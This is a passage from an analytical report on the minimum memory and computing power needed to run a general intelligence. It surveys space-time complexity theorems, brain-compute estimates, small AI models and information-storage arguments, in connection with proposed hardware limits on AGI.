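Ordinary computers can jump straight to any address in memory, which a tape machine cannot do. Williams does not know how to extend the theorem to all programs that use this ability. For these programs, the best general memory bound he cites is still t / log t, which means 64 KiB corresponds to only about 12 million steps.

One could first translate a program for an ordinary computer into one for a tape machine, but the known translation turns t steps into about t² steps. Williams's formula then gives slightly more than t bits, which saves no memory. *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives strong evidence that no translation can do much better. In the paper's task, a scrambling function determines which three entries of a long list the machine must read next. An ordinary computer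 can jump to them, while a tape machine has to wind through much of the list each time. The proof assumes a perfectly random scrambling function, so it leaves open whether the result holds for the functions that real computers use.

Williams's theorem extends to programs that read and write memory in a fixed pattern, if a machine can work out the pattern from the step number using little memory. A plain neural network should qualify, since it does the same multiplications in the same order whatever the input. The theorem also covers Boolean circuits, and *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025) shows that about √(s log s) memory is enough to evaluate a circuit with s gates.

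In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announces joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that extends the result beyond multitape machines. For tape machines that toss coins and may occasionally give a wrong answer, Ben Daniel (2026) shows a much smaller saving in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*. The memory needed for t steps falls only to t/√(log t), so 64 KiB corresponds to about 2.4 million steps.

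All these figures come from upper bounds on memory, so better methods could only raise the number of steps that 64 KiB can cover.

The theorem also leads to a lower bound on time. Some problems solvable with n bits of memory take nearly n² steps on any multitape machine, however much memory it has. Williams gives the example of deciding whether a given program will finish within a given amount of memory. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, November 2026) uses a different method to prove a similar bound for the practical problem of deciding whether a program with nested function calls can ever reach a particular state. For a description of size N, no multitape machine can always answer in substantially fewer than N² steps. Extra memory can therefore reduce the number of steps only up to a point, at least on tape machines.

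### An excluded region

A chart can show memory on the horizontal axis and the number of steps on the vertical axis. Each program that passes the chosen test for general intelligence is a point showing how much memory it uses and how many steps it takes. A machine can run that program if it has at least that much memory and can take at least that many steps. The excluded region contains every machine that cannot run any such program, including the corner where memory and steps are both small. Its edge slopes downwards because fewer steps may be enough when a machine has more memory.

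The edge becomes vertical at the left-hand side of the chart. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps and then repeat itself forever, so more time cannot help. A cap on memory alone could be sufficient, but it would have to be low enough to work even if the machine ran for 2^m steps. Capping steps as well would probably allow a higher cap on memory.

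Block's table would be far to the right because it needs enormous memory, and AIXItl would be far up because it needs an enormous number of steps. No physical machine could reach either point. The programs that matter lie between them, and neither Shieber's limit nor Williams's theorem shows where the boundary is in that region.

Splitting the number of steps into speed and running time adds a third resource that could be limited. Without a deadline, a user can make up for a slow machine by waiting, so a cap on speed alone excludes nothing that a cap on memory would not. A deadline would exclude slow machines, but only because they are slow. A cap on running time also has to apply to the total across interruptions. Otherwise, someone could get around a one-day cap by saving the contents of the memory every evening and continuing the next day.

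A theorem that rules out one machine also rules out every machine with no more of any resource. On this chart, those machines fill a box with the first machine at its outer corner. Two theorems together rule out only the machines that fall inside at least one of their boxes. If one theorem ruled out a machine with 64 KiB of memory running for a century, and another ruled out a machine with a gigabyte running for a second, a machine with a gigabyte running for a century would still be an open case.

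## How small a machine is already known to be enough, or nearly enough?

If a machine can run a general intelligence, the minimum compute needed for one can't exceed what that machine has. Each working example therefore sets an upper bound on that minimum, and smaller examples set tighter bounds. The one example everybody accepts is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Because the brain isn't a digital computer, using it as an upper bound means estimating how much arithmetic would do the same work.

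### The brain in FLOP/s

Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the estimate he summarises in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. His main method counts the signals passed between neurons. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron needs only one FLOP, but Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

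Carlsmith's other methods are rougher. A neural network that sorts photographs into categories uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching that skill takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain requires guessing what share of it does comparable work and how far the network falls short of human vision. Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up", and the highest give 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates that start from the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

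He also considers a physical limit from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Under this limit, a 20-watt computer doing ordinary arithmetic could manage at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, so this is not a strict upper limit on the compute needed to imitate it.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These judgements concern an upper bound and do not give a minimum, which he illustrates with the example of someone who wants to build a bridge across a river. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

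Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If someone proved this for a task that every general intelligence must be able to do, the estimate of the brain's compute would also become a lower bound. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

### From the brain to a gaming PC

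In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card on sale in January 2023, could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate assumes that people have known how to build such an AGI for about three years.

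For speed, he takes the lower count of 10^14 synapses, which gives at most 10^14 spikes arriving per second, and he allows one FLOP per spike. He would cut the total by another factor of about 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not have to imitate neurons, but he admits he doesn't justify that factor. He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative figure, which is slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

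Byrnes's memory estimate starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He guesses that it would compress to about 100 gigabytes and still hold a hundred times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte. He thinks roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores it, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes, or a little under 100 billion bits. This roughly matches what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. Ten gigabytes is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which Byrnes finds believable because synapses also do calculations, and one stored fact may have to be used in a thousand of them.

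The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through the whole ten gigabytes 100 times a second.

Byrnes corrected his memory estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Well-compressed English text of that length takes up about three gigabytes, and Peek also memorised phone books, which compress less well. Byrnes now prefers a ceiling of 100 gigabytes. He also concedes that he had confused the information a brain usefully stores with its storage capacity, and that spare capacity may matter for learning. He kept his 75%, saying that his estimates had room to spare. The new ceiling leaves less room, since a 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. An AGI that needed 100 would not fit on the card, and even a card with enough memory could read through it only ten times a second at the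 4090's read speed.

A commenter on the post objects to the speed estimate because the brain's connections are sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to only a few of the others. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, processing every entry, including zeros. As dense tables, the brain's 10^14 connections become at least 10^15 entries, and updating them 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards. The commenter adds that the card would have to fetch about one byte for every operation. It can fetch only a hundredth of what 10^14 operations a second would require, so the job would take 100 cards even without the zeros.

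Byrnes replies that copying the brain's wiring would take this much, but a programmer would not have to copy it. By his figures, the brain's language areas use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds it takes to think a thought, and GPT-3 does something loosely similar with a tenth of that. The commenter gives a higher figure for GPT-3 and calls the two roughly equal. The comparison can't settle much, because nobody knows how many thoughts one pass through GPT-3 equals. Even if the commenter is right, the upper bound rises only from one gaming PC to a room full of them.

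Some people expect AGI to need more than this. The median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the compute needed five years after someone first demonstrates an AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects it to need much less. As quoted earlier, he thinks a 1995 home computer would be enough if humans wrote the program, and a 286 if a superintelligence wrote it.

| Estimate of what is enough | FLOP/s |
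|---|---|
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 |
| Commenter on Byrnes's post | 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 |
| Byrnes | 10^14 |
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | under 10^8 |
| Yudkowsky, 286 | under 10^6 |

Yudkowsky's two figures are guesses, and Byrnes raises two objections to the one for the 286. The chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects the world is too complicated for that to be enough. (The next section discusses how much a general intelligence has to store.) He also passes on an argument from processing speed. Ordinary 640 × 480 video at 30 frames a second delivers over nine million pixels a second, and a 286 could not perform even a few operations on each. This is a good argument against a 286 that watches video in real time, but it does not rule out general intelligence on a 286, since blind people are generally intelligent.

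### The cost of a simulation is not a minimum

A machine might match a person's intelligence with less computing power than it takes to simulate a brain. An estimate that the simulation takes 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore not a minimum requirement, though people often read it as one. Byrnes illustrates this with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating the thousands of interacting transistors and wires in the calculator's chip, but this takes vastly longer. The amount of computation in the simulation depends on how the calculator works, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how hard multiplication is.

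He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, generally ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz had played the same games with less faithful imitations, most of which needed patches for particular games. Another program simulates every transistor in very old arcade machines, and in 2011 the fastest PC available could not run it quickly enough to play *Pong*, a game from 1972.

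Estimates of the compute needed to simulate the brain vary in the same way. Open Philanthropy cites one estimate of 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecular simulation and another of 10^43 FLOP/s for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith's own range starts at 10^13 FLOP/s. All these figures describe the same organ with the same intelligence, but the highest is 10^30 times the lowest because they are based on different levels of detail.

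Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, build a case for very high requirements on a detailed simulation. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in software, simulated ten million neurons on a supercomputer. The machine drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to get through one second of brain activity, about 30,000 times slower than life. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so at the same slow pace it would need 2.7 gigawatts. A real brain uses 12 watts on their figures. They conclude that the brain is 900 million times as efficient, and multiplying by 30,000 to correct for the slowness gives 2.7 × 10^13. A machine three times as capable as one person would then consume

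12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^14 W

which is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Their main estimate is eight billion times higher, because they think a superintelligence would have to outdo all of humanity together.

The arithmetic contains an error, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 225 million, not 900 million. With the correct figure, a single artificial brain would still use about 200 times the American capacity. The more serious problem is the starting point, because the same reasoning applied to the transistor-by-transistor simulation of *Pong* would wrongly imply that no PC of 2011 could play *Pong*.

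Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but say it must carry out the same amount of computation. They rule out "shortcuts" such as 20,000 lines of very clever code because, they argue, clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable. A proof of a compute limit would have to show that no such shortcut can work, but they assume this. Their calculation gives a fair idea of the resources needed to run a Blue Brain simulation of a whole person, but hardly anyone proposes that as a route to AGI.

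Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for shrinking AI models to run on modest hardware, makes a different argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He starts from the fact that computation takes place in physical space. Arithmetic becomes more efficient as transistors shrink, but moving data to where it is processed does not improve at the same rate. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, he writes, but could not supply data fast enough for the chip to be useful. He thinks graphics cards reached their best performance for the price around 2018, that the one-off improvements since then have nearly run out, and that AI has perhaps one or two years of scaling left.

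This argument is about how much better machines will get. Even if it is right, it doesn't set a minimum for the compute AGI needs, because existing machines would stay as capable as they are now if hardware progress stopped. Dettmers's target is also harder to reach than a compute limit requires, because he counts physical work as part of AGI. His point about moving data matters for the upper bounds, since a figure in FLOP/s leaves out the work of fetching the numbers, as the commenter complained to Byrnes. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026) sets his essay against a reply by Dan Fu, another computer scientist, who argues that developers still leave a lot of performance unused, but this doesn't set a minimum either.

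Yudkowsky rejects brain comparisons more broadly. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he argues that nobody would try to predict a computer's energy use from a body's, or the reverse, because people know in detail how both use energy. He expects comparisons of their computation to look just as arbitrary once people understand how general intelligence works. Ngo objects that learning the details has sometimes moved him away from Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky says that he has specific ideas about how to build AGI but that publishing a correct one would do the world a disservice, so his readers cannot check them.

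### What small machines can do

Chess is a rare case where we can compare an estimate based on the brain with the computing power that turned out to be enough. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using hundreds of special-purpose chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Michael Hippke estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play at the same level on a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop chip from 1994 that performs at most 100 million instructions a second. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is ten million times higher. Even if only 1% of a player's brain worked on the game, an estimate based on that 1% would have been 100,000 times too high.

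Christiano argued similarly in 2018, in remarks that Byrnes quotes, that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes estimates that such a network has under 50 million weights, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that something only as intelligent as a crow, but designed for science, would do science better than people. The obvious objection is that chess is narrow, and a program can exploit its fixed rules in ways that won't carry over to running a business or raising a child.

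Small language models are much less narrow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, available for anyone to download since August 2025, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a reasoning model the company had released that January. gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. At two operations per weight, each token takes about 7 billion FLOP, so producing ten tokens a second takes 72 billion FLOP/s. That is the speed of five or six Raspberry Pis and less than a thousandth of the speed of Byrnes's graphics card. A Cray-1 with enough memory attached would produce a token every 45 seconds.

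Phones can run smaller models. Google's Gemma 3n, also from 2025, has a version that needs about three gigabytes of memory and accepts text, pictures and sound. None of these models is a general intelligence by the definitions in this report. They make more mistakes than the largest models and, like them, do not keep learning from experience as a person does. Still, a PC is enough for conversation, school mathematics and short programs, so it would be too small for general intelligence only if general intelligence needs something beyond these skills.

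Much smaller networks can solve some reasoning puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million weights, about 3,000 times fewer than gpt-oss-20b. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, and runs the same two-layer network repeatedly to revise them, updating the scratchpad several times before each update of the answer. This saves memory but takes more steps. The model scored about 45%, higher than several large language models, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. It also solved about 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 examples.

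The model's 7 million weights, at one byte each, would take up 7 megabytes and just fit in the memory of a Cray-1. But the model is far from a general intelligence, because each kind of puzzle needs its own trained network and none of these networks can hold a conversation. Training for the ARC puzzles included the worked examples from the test puzzles, and the count of 7 million leaves out the codes the system learns for individual puzzles. The model scored only about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its results do show that some puzzles designed to test reasoning need far less stored knowledge than the models that usually attempt them contain.

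Sometimes a small model fails for reasons unrelated to its size. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers describes working with a model of 8 billion weights on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real bugs in software projects. At first the model solved essentially none. Dettmers read its attempts and found that it often misspelled the names of functions it was looking up, then concluded that its approach was wrong. He added a search that accepted near matches, and the score rose to 7%. The model also failed to close its commands properly, and fixing that raised the score to 14%. Similar fixes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored at the time.

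### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers have measured how much less computation it takes each year to reach a fixed level of ability. In the exchange with Yudkowsky that Byrnes quotes, Ngo cites an OpenAI result showing a 44-fold reduction for image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Language models have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold reduction each year.

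These figures are for training, but a limit on M concerns running the finished program. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, is more relevant. It finds that the number of weights needed to match a given set of test scores halves about every three and a half months. Some of that gain may come from training small models on the outputs of large ones, or on material that resembles the tests, so the trend probably overstates how quickly the number of weights needed for general ability is falling.

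The trend is also an unreliable guide to very small machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 by testing the main inventions on small models. Even after adding results from other research, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer design. Small models have therefore improved much more slowly than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

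The compute requirement must also stop falling somewhere, because a machine with no memory and no speed can do nothing, but the trend doesn't show where. Going from Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s to the Commodore 64's 25,000 takes 32 halvings. At one halving every eight months, a naive extrapolation would put AGI on a Commodore 64 in about 21 years, and on a machine half as fast eight months later.

The hardware required by the best known program falls each year, but the true minimum stays the same. In a discussion under *the fatal agi hardware gap*, Josh Cogliati describes this minimum as an actual physical constant, the least hardware that would be enough whatever the technology, and adds that it may not be possible to determine.

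### Safe experiments

The direct way to lower the upper bound is to build an AGI on a small computer, which Cogliati considers rather dangerous. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* he suggests safer substitutes, such as finding the smallest computers that can play chess or Go at expert level. Hippke has already estimated that a 486 could play chess at world-champion level. In the early 1980s, David Horne wrote a chess program for the Sinclair ZX81 that used only 672 bytes, but it follows only most of the rules and plays badly. The smallest machine capable of expert play lies somewhere between these two.

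Cogliati's other experiment uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change in step according to one simple rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and its neighbours'. In some of these grids, a pattern of cells can act as a universal computer constructor, which can run any program and also build a copy of itself. In an eight-state automaton devised by the computer scientist Edgar Codd, 94,794 cells are enough for such a pattern. Each cell's state takes three bits to record, so the whole pattern fits in about 35,500 bytes, a little over half of a Commodore 64's memory. The finished copy would not fit beside it without some compression.

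As Cogliati says, storing a pattern that somebody else designed proves little. He wants to know instead how much computing power it takes to design one. The tester would give the program the rule for an unfamiliar automaton only after it had started running, so that it could not have a stored answer. The program would then have to produce a working constructor for that automaton. The task requires planning and engineering in a world the program has not seen before, but whatever it builds exists only inside the automaton's grid.

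A small machine that succeeded would set an upper bound on the compute needed for this kind of design. Its program might not be general, though, because it might contain methods that work only on cellular automata. A proof that small machines must fail would not rule out general intelligence on them, since most people could not design a self-copying computer in an unfamiliar grid either.

Actual failures would prove even less than that because, like the Cray-1's long record, they cover only the programs people have tried. Failures can reasonably make someone less confident that a good program will turn up soon, but how much less confident they should be depends on the searchers' skill, which improves over time.

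If Hippke's estimate is right, the 486s on people's desks in February 1996 were powerful enough to defeat the world chess champion in a match, and lacked only the right program. That month, Kasparov beat Deep Blue by four points to two, which looked at the time like evidence that even a purpose-built supercomputer was not enough.

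## Can a small memory hold what a general intelligence has to know?

If a general intelligence has to know more than a machine can store, no program, however clever, will make that machine generally intelligent. An argument about storage might therefore prove that no such program exists, which a failed search for one cannot do.

Cogliati relies on this argument for his lowest limits. In *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, he calls 64 KiB of total storage "definitely" low enough to prevent an AGI that could gain independence, and 2 MiB "very likely" low enough. He supports these limits with a few short calculations, mostly about language.

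### Squeezing a vocabulary

Cogliati takes 20,000 words as a typical human vocabulary and writes in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* that it would not fit in the Commodore 64's 65,536 bytes "without compression". He is right, since a list of only 10,000 words that he cites takes up 75,880 bytes. But word lists are easy to compress. In *The Big Squeeze*, Bentley compressed an alphabetical list of 71,661 words from 9.65 bytes per word to 1.95. Neighbours in such a list often begin with the same letters, so he replaced the shared letters with a count. After "aardvark", for example, "aardwolf" becomes "4wolf". He then replaced common groups of letters, such as "ness", with a single character each and ran a standard compression program. At 1.95 bytes per word, 20,000 words take up 39,000 bytes, though a shorter list would probably compress a little less well because its neighbours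 share fewer letters.

The Unix spelling checker, developed at Bell Labs, ran on a minicomputer whose programs could use 65,536 bytes, the same amount of memory as a Commodore 64. McIlroy (1995), in *Development of a Spelling List*, describes fitting 30,000 words into 52,000 of those bytes. His method turns each word into a number and discards the spelling, so the checker can recognise a word but cannot produce one. A machine that has to talk would need the spellings. A colleague's method kept them and came within 20% of the same size, or at most about 62,000 bytes. Rules save even more space. A list that contains "bake" doesn't need "baker" if the program has a rule for "-er", and McIlroy estimates that 25,500 of his entries cover well over 100,000 English words.

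Cogliati recognises that a list of words is not much use without their meanings. Language programs often represent a meaning as a word vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar words get similar numbers. He assumes 100 numbers per word at one byte each, so 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words. The experiments in *Word2Bits* (2018) produced good vectors with only one or two bits per number. At one bit each, the same memory would hold about 42,000 words. But vectors of 300 to 500 numbers are more typical, and with 300 one-bit numbers the total drops to about 14,000 words. A program could also represent meanings in some other way.

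Cogliati's other evidence about 512 KiB is SHRDLU, a program from about 1970 that could discuss toy blocks and had a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words. By his figures it needed between 450 and 630 KiB, so it might not even have fit, though this is evidence from only one program.

His memory estimate for the simulation can be reduced even further. The 72,000 bytes for 1,000 molecules fall to 36,000 if the program overwrites the old state as it runs. The nine numbers for each molecule are presumably its position, velocity and acceleration in three directions. The program can calculate accelerations from the positions when needed, so it only has to store six numbers per molecule, or 24,000 bytes in total. Using less precise two-byte numbers would halve that to 12,000.

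### What a speaker knows

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. They measured learning as a reduction in uncertainty, so a learner who narrows eight equally likely possibilities down to one gains three bits. Their totals cover five kinds of knowledge:

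| Knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| How each word sounds | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| What each word means | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Meanings make up 96% of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions, a number they took from earlier research. To estimate the size of these regions, they compared the distances between near and distant words in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. This suggested that learning a word provides between half a bit and two bits per dimension. At one bit per dimension, 40,000 words and idioms come to 12 million bits.

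The figure for grammar is only 697 bits, or 87 bytes. It comes from counting the possible ways to group the words in each of 111 textbook sentences. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes one bit of information. A program that could group the words of new sentences would need far more than 697 bits. The estimates therefore cover what a learner has to find out, but not the program needed to use it.

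The best guess of 12.5 million bits is about 1.5 megabytes, nearly 24 times what 64 KiB can hold. It would fit in 2 MiB, with about a quarter of the memory free for a program. At that size, the storage argument supports Cogliati's lower limit but not his higher one. But the low estimate is only one and a half times the capacity of 64 KiB, and the high estimate is more than twice that of 2 MiB.

Mollica and Piantadosi call their low figure a "lower bound", but it is a cautious estimate, not a theorem. For meanings, it assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to its word. A machine would also have to store the concepts themselves, which the figure doesn't include. Their best guess may be too high, because it allows 300 bits for "poodle" and another 300 for "terrier", although a compact program could store what dogs have in common once. But all the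 totals leave out some knowledge of language, such as tone of voice and how context changes what people mean.

### A lifetime of memories

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much a person remembers about everything, including language. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. Other people took some of the tests without having seen the material, which showed how many answers a person could guess. He divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent memorising, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out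 skills such as riding a bicycle. Byrnes's estimate of ten gigabytes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is 80 times as large.

Landauer's total is 1,900 times as large as 64 KiB and 60 times as large as 2 MiB. But a general intelligence might need far less than a person remembers, since people can forget many faces and tunes without becoming less intelligent. When a critic challenged the figure, Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

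Alan Turing had guessed the same number. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to do well in his imitation game, now known as the Turing test, "at any rate against a blind man". He thought the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions. For comparison, he gave the Encyclopaedia Britannica's capacity as 2 × 10^9 bits.

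Turing's figure was a guess at how much storage would be enough, so it does not support any minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his prediction that in about fifty years computers with this much storage would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute test. The programs that entered the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, came nowhere near that standard, but better programs might have met it with the same storage.

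### Knowledge in a neural network

The estimates so far count information but not how much memory is needed to keep it in a usable form. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. As the number of strings grew, the amount a model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

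Other kinds of data give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models could store about 2 bits per weight when they learned invented facts. Rounding each weight to 8 bits made no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the figure to 0.7 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per weight for models that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per weight for factual knowledge.

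At 3.6 bits per weight, storing Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess would require about 3.5 million weights. At 16 bits each, those weights would take up 7 megabytes, more than four times as much space as the information itself. Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, with 8-bit weights, gives about 6 megabytes. Such a model could hold a speaker's knowledge of English in the memory of a Cray-1 but not in 2 MiB. A proof about all programs could not assume this limitation of current neural networks, because an ordinary compressed file wastes far less space.

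The amount of text a model learns from also doesn't show how much memory it needs. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store only about one bit for every 500 tokens. In their experiments, models memorised text until they were full, then began to learn general patterns instead.

### Starting small and learning

Babies grow from knowing no words to knowing thousands. If general intelligence is the ability to learn, a small program might have it from the start and acquire its knowledge later. Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and the machine's structure to hereditary material.

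The human genome is a rough measure of how much information a person starts with. It has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so at two bits per letter it contains about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's synapses, far too little to specify every connection separately, so growth and experience must supply the rest. If one ignores what the egg cell contributes, 750 megabytes is enough to specify a system that becomes generally intelligent with the right upbringing. The part that matters may be much smaller, because much of the genome has nothing in particular to do with the brain.

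But 750 megabytes is more than 11,000 times 64 KiB, so the genome doesn't show that a general intelligence could start on a Commodore 64. Anyone who thinks it could would have to argue that less than one part in 11,000 of the genome matters, perhaps because intelligence comes mostly from a simple learning rule. Cogliati's guess that 64 KiB could hold the code to train a transformer makes this more plausible, although running that code would take a much larger machine.

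The machine has to store what it learns, whatever the size of its starting program. The blank sheets in Turing's notebook are also memory, so they count towards the size of the machine. If a learning program takes up 20,000 bytes of a Commodore 64, only 45,536 bytes remain for everything it learns. The genome argument is therefore a good objection to a limit on the size of the programs people may load, but not to a limit on total memory.

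A general intelligence might not need to hold all its knowledge at once. It could learn a trade, practise it, and then overwrite it with the next one. If the examiner supplied a textbook with every task, the machine would need enough memory for the most demanding task, which could be far less than it would need to store everything an adult knows.

The machine would need some language throughout, but it need not be English. Turing cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other". A teacher could use an artificial language with a thousand words. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is 312 bits per word for sound, meaning and frequency, so a thousand words would take up 39,000 bytes and fit in a Commodore 64's memory.

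### What counting can prove

One step of the storage argument is a theorem. Suppose an examiner takes 40,000 words and 40,000 concepts that a machine already knows, and pairs them at random. The machine can study the list for any length of time, but the examiner then takes it away and asks for the meaning of every word. There are 40,000! possible pairings. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 553,809, which is how Mollica and Piantadosi got their low estimate for meanings. A Commodore 64 has only 524,288 bits of memory, so it has fewer possible states than there are pairings, and at least two pairings must leave it in the same state. It will give the same answers for both and get at least one of them wrong.

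No program can avoid this, even one written by aliens. The proof still works if the machine may get 4% of the words wrong, because it would then need at least 529,000 bits. (A later section covers deeper theorems about the memory that learning requires.)

The theorem rules out general intelligence on a Commodore 64 only if every general intelligence must be able to pass this test, which is an assumption. Learning English doesn't require memorising a random pairing, since anyone who knows "bake" can guess "baker". A programmer who knows the test will be in English can also build the regularities of English into the program beforehand.

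Knowledge that looks large may have a very short description. Bentley recalls Ed McCreight's remark that the most compact way to store a set of prime numbers is a program that computes them. Recording whether each odd number below a billion is prime takes 62.5 megabytes, while a program that computes the same information takes a few lines. Nobody has proved that an adult's knowledge of English can't be described in 64 KiB. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is a reason to doubt that it can, but their method doesn't rule it out.

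The result also depends on the number of words. Mollica and Piantadosi cite estimates that a typical college student knows 12,000 to 17,000 word families, counting "dog" and "dogs" as one. Storing a random pairing of 17,000 words takes about 214,000 bits, less than half of a Commodore 64's memory, so this proof would no longer exclude the machine. To exclude a machine with 2 MiB of memory, the examiner would need more than 900,000 words, over 20 times the vocabulary that Mollica and Piantadosi assume for an adult.

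## Could one check every program that fits on a small machine?

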